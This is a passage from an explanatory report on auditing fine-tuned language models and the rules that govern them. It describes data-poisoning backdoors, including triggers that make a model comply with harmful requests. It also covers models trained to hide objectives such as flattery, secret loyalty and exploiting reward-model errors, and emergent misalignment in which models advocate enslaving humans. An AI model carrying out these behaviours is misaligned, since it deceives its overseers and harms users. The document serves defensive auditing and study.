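A document inventory lists every file in the training set, with its version and date, who added it and who may read it. It should also list the text engineers made from each file, such as synthetic passages or question-answer pairs, and the documents they held out for testing. A hospital could then check that it trained its model on the current procedure 14, with the forty-minute wait, and not on last year's version.

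The inventory is much more useful if nobody can alter it afterwards without being noticed. Software can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, like the one that Wnuan's developers made for their test. To cover a whole collection, it joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair,

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2),$$

and repeats this until only one is left. The structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. If the hospital gives the root to an auditor before training, it can't swap a document later without changing the root.

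To show that procedure 14 was in the collection, the hospital supplies the file and one fingerprint from each level of the tree. For 100,000 documents that takes 17 fingerprints, usually 544 bytes in total, and the auditor sees no other document. If the tree is sorted by fingerprint, the hospital can also show that a file is absent by producing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This rules out only an exact copy, because the same procedure with a new date at the top would have a different fingerprint.

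A fingerprint alone can reveal a short text, because anyone who knows that a file says "wait N minutes" can compute the fingerprint for every likely N and see which one matches. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number first, and it still ties the owner to one version of the file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends the commitment to the documents' sources, licences and preprocessing, and to limits on how much of each source the training may use.

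A commitment shows that the list of files has not changed, but not that the engineers trained on exactly those files or that the files are safe to train on.

### How few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor

Someone who can add files to the collection may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model can therefore pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

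Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Through the data they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

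They measured the backdoor by how much the perplexity of the model's text rose when the prompt contained the trigger. A rise above 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240, and the larger ones with roughly 400 to 500.

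The fine-tuning experiment is closer to what an owner of private documents does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. How often the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, or with a similar phrase in its place, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A hospital that tested only refusals and general ability would probably have approved the model.

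This does not prove that 250 files could corrupt any model. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but three examples were too few to show a pattern.

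An attacker also needs a way to get files into the collection. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and it is probably a bigger one for a hospital's internal documents than for the public web. Still, contractors often write fine-tuning examples and many employees can edit shared files, which is a good reason for the inventory to record who added each file.

A large collection doesn't protect its owner against planted files, and it makes them harder to find with spot checks. Someone might plant 250 files, for example. That number comes from the pretraining experiment, because nobody knows how many an attack on private documents would need.

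| Files in the collection | Planted share | Files to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | about 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | about 12,000 |

The reader also has to recognise the planted file. Pages of gibberish would stand out, but a plausible procedure with an odd phrase in it might not. Checking who added or changed files shortly before training is likely to find more planted files than reading documents at random.

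### vTune: marking the data to check that a provider used it

A dishonest company hired to train a model could return the base model unchanged and charge for the work. The customer can use a harmless backdoor to guard against this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such check, called vTune.

1. The customer shows a few of its training examples to a strong language model, which writes instructions for producing text that would fit in with them.
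2. A second model follows those instructions to generate two phrases, a trigger and a signature. The signature has to be so improbable that nobody could guess it.
3. The customer copies a small number of its examples, adds the trigger to the end of each question and the signature to the start of each answer, and shuffles the copies into the data.
4. The provider trains the model without knowing which examples are marked.
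5. The customer asks some of the marked questions and counts the answers that begin with the exact signature.

The statistical test asks how likely a provider would be to pass by guessing. Let $q$ be the probability of the most likely signature that the second model could have written. If the customer asks $N$ marked questions and requires a share $r$ of the answers to match, the chance of passing is at most

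$$p = \sum_{k=rN}^{N} \binom{N}{k} q^k (1-q)^{N-k}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tried this on seven datasets, including recipes, medical questions and computer code. They usually marked 0.5 per cent of the examples and required 10 per cent of the signatures to appear. They reported p-values from about $10^{-33}$ to $10^{-45}$. Models that had not been fine-tuned gave the signatures a probability too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

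These p-values look more exact than they are. The formula assumes the answers are independent guesses, but every marked example has the same signature, so a provider that guessed it once would pass every time. The realistic chance of guessing is therefore $q$ itself. Zhang and colleagues also estimated $q$ from 1,600 generated phrases rather than proving an upper limit. Neither problem matters much in practice, because a long random phrase is almost impossible to guess.

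The method adds about 1 per cent to the provider's work, and about ten questions were enough to detect the signature in every configuration tested. Performance on the customer's own task was about the same with and without the marks. The signature appeared on 61 to 100 per cent of marked questions with Gemma 2B, and on 36 to 100 per cent with Llama 2 7B, which did worst on Japanese news summaries. OpenAI's fine-tuning service passed with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced the signature every time.

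A more serious weakness is that a provider could train on only part of the data and still pass. If 50 of 10,000 examples were marked, a provider that trained on a random tenth would have a 57 per cent chance of including at least five marked ones. In an experiment with recipes, five were enough for the model to learn the signature. All the marks are alike, so the model would probably respond to the other marked questions too. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a provider would have to train on about half the data for an even chance of passing, but they assume a pass mark of 50 per cent and a model that responds only to the marked questions it has seen.

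A customer could address this by giving each department's documents their own trigger and signature, with about ten marked examples each. A provider that used a tenth of the data would then train on about one example of each pair, and in the recipe experiment one or two examples were too few for the model to learn the pair. vTune still can't show whether the provider trained all the weights or used LoRA, how many passes it made, or whether it added data of its own.

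vTune depends on marks that are hard to find, and this is bad news for anyone searching for poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious patterns in 11 marked datasets. It found the marks in only one, a set of 100 examples of which 10 were marked. Searching for repeated phrases was more promising in some cases. In two of five datasets, a search for the most frequent ten-word phrases reached part of the signature after covering only 0.5 per cent of the examples. In the medical dataset it had to cover 49 per cent. Hospital documents are full of standard headings and warnings, so a search like this would produce many false alarms, but it is cheap enough to run anyway.

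### Proving how the provider trained the model

Stronger evidence has to cover the training computation itself. In proof-of-learning, the provider saves copies of the weights during training and records which examples it used between copies. An auditor then repeats some of the steps and compares the results with the saved copies. This requires the data and a lot of computing power. The comparison also has to allow some error, because hardware doesn't give exactly the same result twice. Later research, some of it by the method's inventors, found ways for a dishonest provider to exploit that allowance.

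A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For fine-tuning, Akgül and colleagues define the statement roughly as "training these public weights on the committed dataset, using the declared steps, produces the released model." The provider first publishes its commitment to the dataset. It then translates each training step into arithmetic that a proof system can check, proves the step, and combines all the proofs into one. The auditor checks only the final proof. In one version of the system, the auditor doesn't learn which examples the provider used at each step.

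Such proofs have been far too slow for language models. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 15 minutes per training step on an image model with about 10 million parameters. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for LoRA with 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and an auditor can check it in under 0.2 seconds. The method has to simplify the arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

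Those figures would make proofs practical for some high-stakes uses, but they need independent confirmation. The paper is a preprint, and its long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing are a reason to doubt its results. For now, most owners would benefit more from training on their own machines and keeping good records.

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a narrower proof that the adapted weights differ from the base weights only within agreed limits. The owner can limit the overall size of the change, the number of weights that change, or the change's rank. For example, if a contract allows only LoRA matrices of rank 4, a provider that secretly makes a change of rank 20 can't produce a valid proof. The auditor doesn't need the documents or the weights.

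To prove the size of a change, the software gives every entry of the difference $\Delta$ between the two sets of weights a random plus or minus sign and adds them up:

$$z = \sum_i r_i \Delta_i, \qquad r_i = \pm 1.$$

The typical size of $z$ is $\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$, so large changes tend to produce large sums. The provider computes $z$ for many random patterns of signs and proves that every sum is below a threshold. Shang and Chen state their limit in a different measure, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which $\Delta$ can stretch any input. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the square root above can be 64 times the spectral norm, so an honest provider within the stated limit could fail the test. A contract should instead state the limit as the square root, which is what the sums measure.

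Proof of which data a provider used does not show how the model behaves. If the collection was poisoned, a perfect proof confirms only that the provider trained on poisoned data. Shang and Chen also state that their proofs do not certify behaviour, since small changes in the weights can have large effects.

### Comparing the two models' answers

Every test described so far starts with someone deciding what to look for. An owner who still has the base model can also compare it with the adapted one and look for differences of any kind.

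The simplest way to find changes no test anticipated is to send the original and adapted models thousands of ordinary prompts, such as old help-desk messages and general questions unrelated to the documents. For each prompt, the software measures the difference between the models' next-token probabilities, for example with the KL divergence used in distillation. It then ranks the prompts by this difference, and staff read the answers to the highest-ranked ones. Large differences are expected on questions about procedure 14, but staff should investigate any on unrelated questions, such as one about holiday plans.

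Rare behaviour may not appear even in thousands of answers. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) addressed this by exaggerating the difference between two models. If $z$ is a model's raw score for a token, the software generates text using

$$z_{\text{adapted}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{adapted}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

Suppose training raised a token's score by 2. With $\alpha = 3$, the software adds another 6, which makes the token about 400 times more likely relative to tokens whose scores did not change. Text that the adapted model would write once in thousands of answers might then appear once in every few dozen. The exaggerated text only suggests what to investigate, because the adapted model may never write it. The method also won't reveal a backdoor that has no effect on the model until its trigger appears in a prompt.

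### Reading the difference inside the models

Training can leave traces in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of general pretraining text. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the base model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result:

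$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\big).$$

They interpret this difference in two ways. One technique translates it into the words it most resembles, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. The other adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. A model trained on risky financial advice then promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

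To measure how informative the traces were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each of 33 models had been trained on. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. A grader marked each description from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic and 4 or more meant that it had found specific details.

| What the agent had | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
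|---|---|---|
| Traces, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No traces, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by becoming slightly more likely to write about cakes in any context. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the fine-tuned models, the models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

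Mixing in unrelated text greatly weakened the traces. When general text made up half of the training samples, the agent no longer averaged above 2 for any model tested, and much smaller amounts also had a clear effect. Wnuan's training data also included general examples, so that model might not be easy to read this way. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. They found weaker but partly readable traces in models adapted to a field, which are closer to a hospital's model.

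The method's main limitation for an owner is that it reveals what most of the training data had in common. The hospital already knows that its model trained on nursing procedures, and a few hundred poisoned files among 100,000 would barely change the average. Comparing the new model with last year's adapted version might be more useful than comparing it with the base model, because most of the hospital's subject matter would cancel out.

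The traces may also let anyone who has the weights of both the base and adapted models learn roughly what the private documents are about. An agency that shares its LoRA file with a contractor could reveal the subject of a secret project, even if the model never repeats a sentence from the documents.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

An audit for hidden objectives looks for a purpose or habit that the model doesn't reveal when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting known mistakes in the software that rates answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it by probing the model's behaviour, inspecting its activations and searching its training data. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or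 training data, failed. An outside auditor of a private model may well have the same limited access as the fourth team.

One model is too few to show which methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than most models studied in this field. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which it had supposedly appeared. Many of the models readily described the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to.

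An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and signals that steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and many openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
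| Conversation and many samples in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many samples in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |

The last two techniques come from Marks and colleagues. They can work because the models learned to conceal the behaviour when answering as an assistant, but may still reveal it when writing something else. A second language model generated the prompts for the three best tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than it did with ordinary conversation.

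Petri's average was low, but its usefulness varied by behaviour. The agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 without them. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 investigations with the transcripts and 60 without them. An owner should therefore use more than one method, and shouldn't assume that a more elaborate one will find more.

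Tools that read a model's activations helped the agent with some models trained on documents. Averaged over five such tools, the agent's success rate on the easier of these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Even when a tool produced good evidence, the agent often failed to use it, mistook noise for a signal or drew the wrong conclusion. An expert might do better with the same evidence, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test that.

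The hidden behaviours also show that limiting changes to a model's weights guarantees little about how it behaves. Sheshadri and colleagues planted them using LoRA matrices of rank 64. Before the 56 models were trained to conceal these behaviours, a provider could have proved that it had made only a rank-64 change to each one.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training can have strange effects even when nobody plants a hidden objective. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model with 32 billion parameters, though the same model would also give normal answers.

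The models volunteered harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from no longer refusing harmful requests. In another experiment, the models wrote flawed code only when a trigger was present. Their broader misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, which might worry a hospital whose archive contains withdrawn procedures. But the training data in those experiments was all bad, while a hospital's withdrawn procedures are mostly sensible and make up a small part of its collection. The effect also depends on the apparent purpose of the data. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for the flawed code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Labelling withdrawn procedures as withdrawn may help for a similar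 reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A simple precaution is to ask the base and adapted models the same open questions about unrelated subjects, such as what they would do with more power or how to deal with a difficult relative. Each question needs repeating many times because the effect is inconsistent. Reading the models' activations can also help. Minder and colleagues examined six models of this type, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. Their agent reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of them using only traces in the activations.

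### From test models to ordinary ones

These results come mostly from models that researchers built to have one strange property. Such models are in some ways easier to audit than a hospital's, because nearly all their special training data concerns a single theme and the auditor knows there is something to find. Minder and colleagues warn that the strong traces they measured are probably artificial, and advise other researchers to mix in unrelated data when building test models.

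AuditBench's models are harder to audit in one respect, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to conceal their behaviour. An accidental change in a hospital's model would not involve such training, so it is worth asking an adapted model how it behaves and what it was trained to do. The answer is weak evidence, though, since a model may have a habit it can't describe.

There is also little evidence about false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent had ten guesses. A hospital that received ten guesses about its own model would have to investigate all of them, and they might all be wrong.

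The best way to find out whether a method works on a particular collection is to try it there. The hospital can train one test copy on its documents alone and others on the same documents plus data that teaches a harmless hidden behaviour at several strengths. It then asks auditors to say which copies have been altered and how. If they can't find a behaviour taught by 1 per cent of the training data, their failure to find anything in the real model is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

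Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a serious hidden behaviour. Suppose also that an audit would find such a behaviour 58 per cent of the time, as with the best tool in AuditBench, and would raise a false alarm for one clean model in ten. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.05.$$

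The search has halved the estimated chance that the hospital's model has a hidden behaviour. If the method found only 20 per cent of the hidden behaviours in the hospital's own test copies, that chance would be about 9 per cent, hardly lower than before the audit.

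## What regulators and standards require in high-stakes use

The rules for high-stakes uses mostly settle which organisation is responsible for a model after somebody changes it, what that organisation has to test and document, and which officials may see the evidence. The organisation usually decides what result is good enough. For example, no law or standard would settle whether a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden behaviour is low enough for the hospital to deploy its model.

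### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI product, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that only uses the product is a deployer and has lighter duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built from them, so a deployer that adapts a model could count as the provider of a model, a system, both or neither.

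The test for models is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). An organisation that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As an indicator of such a change, the European Commission (2025) uses the amount of computation:

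$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original training}}.$$

Adapting a model to private documents almost never takes that much computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so for training that updates every weight of the same model, the limit is about a third of the original tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the limit is about 5 trillion. One pass through the 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text is about 1/11,000 of that.

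Owners often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. At roughly six operations per weight per token, a 32-billion-parameter model would reach the lower limit after about 170 billion tokens, which is about 380 times EntiGraph's entire output. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and calls the criterion forward-looking.

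An organisation that crossed the limit would have to document only its own changes, including the new training data. But it would also have to publish a summary of the content it trained on, which could be awkward if its documents are secret. If the original model had systemic risk, the organisation would have the additional duties for such models, including evaluating the modified model and notifying the Commission.

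Who does the training also matters. In *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick notes that under the European Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, the Commission assesses each case individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will base enforcement on these interpretations, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

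The computation limit is easy to check but a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The fine-tuning runs that weakened refusals used a tiny fraction of the computation used to train their base models. The Commission intends the limit to determine when a modified general model needs its own paperwork, not whether its behaviour has changed. An owner whose modification falls below the limit therefore still has good reason to re-test the model.

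### The other route, through the purpose of the system

A private owner is much more likely to become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as assessing whether individuals can repay a loan, and also covers safety components of certain regulated products and some of those products themselves. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system mainly by its intended purpose, which providers must describe consistently in their instructions, contracts and marketing (Mondaq, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

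Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says an organisation can become the provider of a system it didn't develop by putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. None of these depends on the amount of computation used. Suppose a bank adapts a general model to its loan files. If staff use it to look up lending policy, the use is probably not high-risk. If they use it to judge individual applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no training and only wrote a prompt.

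When this happens, the original provider of the system is no longer responsible for that version but must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This help would be useful to a hospital that has the documents but not the model's weights.

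However, the duty to cooperate has a large exception for original providers that have clearly specified that their systems may not be turned into high-risk ones. Developers can put this restriction in their terms of use, and a hospital should look for it before choosing a base model.

Companies that supply a model to the provider of a high-risk system have a separate duty to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Makers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means a hospital that downloads an open general-purpose model and builds a high-risk system on it needs a written agreement with the developer, who may not know the hospital is using the model. The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines, so the requirement will probably need to be clarified.

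### What the high-risk rules require, and when

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules. Under current law, the postponed rules will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The listed uses include credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The Act's bans and its duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply.

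Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act doesn't make clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, for example when a private hospital deploys a model in 2027 and retrains it every year.

The duties cover much of what an owner would want to know about an adapted model. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose, and must take account of the setting where people will use the system. A test set of published nursing questions would be hard to defend for the hospital's model. Providers must also record where the data came from, which is a legal reason to keep the document inventory.

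Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. It also requires protection, where appropriate, against threats that include data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. A backdoor or a leaked patient record could therefore be a compliance failure, but the Act doesn't specify how to test for either.

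Providers must draw up technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and design the system to log its operation automatically. For most of the listed uses, including credit assessment, providers assess their own compliance. Medical devices in the higher risk classes must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance for a system that keeps learning don't count. An owner who expects to retrain every year should therefore describe the retraining and its limits in the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's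 AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June. The technical standards that would give providers a recognised way to comply were also unfinished in May. Data Protection Report counted three public drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, with most of the others still in preparation.

### Confidential evidence under the AI Act

National authorities can demand a provider's technical documentation and its training and testing data, but must keep business secrets confidential. A hospital that adapts another company's model would usually answer to a national authority. The AI Office supervises systems mainly when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and its general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, the Office can order access to those systems, inspect premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors.

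These powers let officials see evidence that the public can't. They don't ensure that officials examine it before deployment, because most providers of listed uses do their own assessments and authorities have limited staff.

The rules on bias testing make outside checks harder in one respect. The Omnibus lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias when other data isn't adequate. But no other party may have access to the data, and the provider must delete it after correcting the bias. A hospital that relied on this permission could show an outside auditor its method and totals, but not the records behind them. To let the auditor repeat the test, the hospital would need a different legal basis for sharing the records.

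### Medical devices and planned retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Whether the hospital's model qualifies could depend on its design. US law excludes some software that supports health professionals from this category. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A retrieval system that displays procedure 14 beside its answer has a reasonable case for meeting that condition, and a stronger one than a closed-book model that states "forty minutes" without a source.

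Software that counts as a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission before sale, and significant changes can require another application. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application.

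A plan can include adaptation to a particular hospital, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer could commit to retraining on local notes, testing on held-out notes, and withdrawing any version that scored below a stated threshold. The manufacturer would remain responsible. If the hospital retrained the device itself, outside the plan, and significantly changed its performance or purpose, the hospital could count as a manufacturer under US rules.

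The FDA's broader advice on testing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is labeled "Not for implementation", and the final version is on the FDA's B-list of planned guidance. The draft includes an example model card, a short description of a model and its performance, which could go into the public summary of an application. Reviewers can see the confidential evidence behind the card, but doctors and patients see only the summary.

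In 2023, the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing guiding principles for planned changes, but these are only advisory. DCB0160, a safety standard for health software in England's National Health Service (NHS), demands more of hospitals. Its 2018 version requires the organisation deploying the software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and reassess them when the software changes. The standard applies whether or not the software is a medical device, so it could cover the hospital's procedure assistant. However, the clinical safety officer usually works for the hospital, and the standard doesn't require an outside body to repeat the tests.

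### US banks and the guidance that leaves out generative AI

Large US banks checked their models against SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011, until the regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, applies to statistical models and to AI, except for generative AI and agentic AI (which can take actions on its own). A footnote excludes these two kinds as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them, so the guidance does not cover a language model adapted to a bank's loan files.

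The exclusion is unfortunate because the principles would suit adapted models well, and a bank could still apply them voluntarily. The guidance advises banks to validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it as clients and markets change. It recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from skilled, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. It also advises banks to validate models from outside vendors, even when the vendors won't reveal their data or code.

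Some adapted models that the guidance doesn't cover may still affect models that it does. Suppose a language model extracts each applicant's income from loan files, and a traditional credit-scoring model then uses those figures. The guidance covers the scoring model, and the quality of its inputs is one of the risks the bank should assess. The bank would therefore have good reason to check the extracted incomes.

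SR 26-2 is also looser than its predecessor. The 2011 guidance advised banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model and how often it changes. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

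There is a case for leaving generative AI out of the guidance, because the old methods assume a numerical output, such as a predicted default, that can be compared with an outcome. A paragraph about lending policy has no such outcome, so applying rules designed for credit scores to it might have produced a lot of paperwork and little useful testing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) is more critical and says that banks now have to work out the risks alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promises in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

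Bank supervisors can examine a bank's internal test results but normally keep them confidential. A customer refused a loan therefore could not learn from the supervisor's file how often the bank's model misreads income statements.

### Defence rules written for weapons and acquisition programmes

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so armed forces largely write their own rules. The Pentagon's best-known one is Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires realistic testing before such a weapon enters service. After a software change, testers must run regression tests (repeats of earlier tests) to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and must test any new way the system can operate.

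That is close to what an owner of an adapted model needs, but the directive covers only weapons. A model that summarises intelligence reports for an analyst is not a weapon, even if someone later uses its summary to help choose a target. A Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems more generally. It is part of the rules for programmes that acquire equipment and software, and it isn't obvious how those rules would apply to a commercial model that the department retrains every few months.

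The department has also made it easier to skip such steps. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, the defence secretary asked for new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that can waive internal requirements, including those on testing. The Pentagon's independent test office had already lost about half its staff in 2025. Thirty days may be enough to repeat automated tests, but it is unlikely to be enough for cleared experts to write new questions from classified reports, train a model on those reports and mark its answers.

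The UK Ministry of Defence's broader AI rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI across the ministry, including office software and weapons. It requires teams to manage testing and risk throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers accountable. The people responsible for each system set its measures and pass marks.

In both countries, only people with the right clearance can see the evidence, and most of them work for the organisation that wants to use the system or for one of its suppliers. The public rules may also be incomplete, since classified instructions could add or remove requirements.

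### NIST and ISO: managing AI and testing it

Organisations outside these fields, and many inside them, use voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile lists 12 risks, including data privacy and confabulation (its term for confidently stated false content), and suggests about 200 actions.

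For adapted models, the NIST profile's most useful suggestion is to reassess the risks after fine-tuning or adding retrieval. The profile also suggests checking the sources that a model cites and warns against judging its abilities from a few unsystematic trials. A hospital could turn these suggestions into a reasonable list of things to test, but it would have to design the tests itself because the profile doesn't specify how many questions to ask or how to mark the answers. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise the general framework, so the profile may change too.

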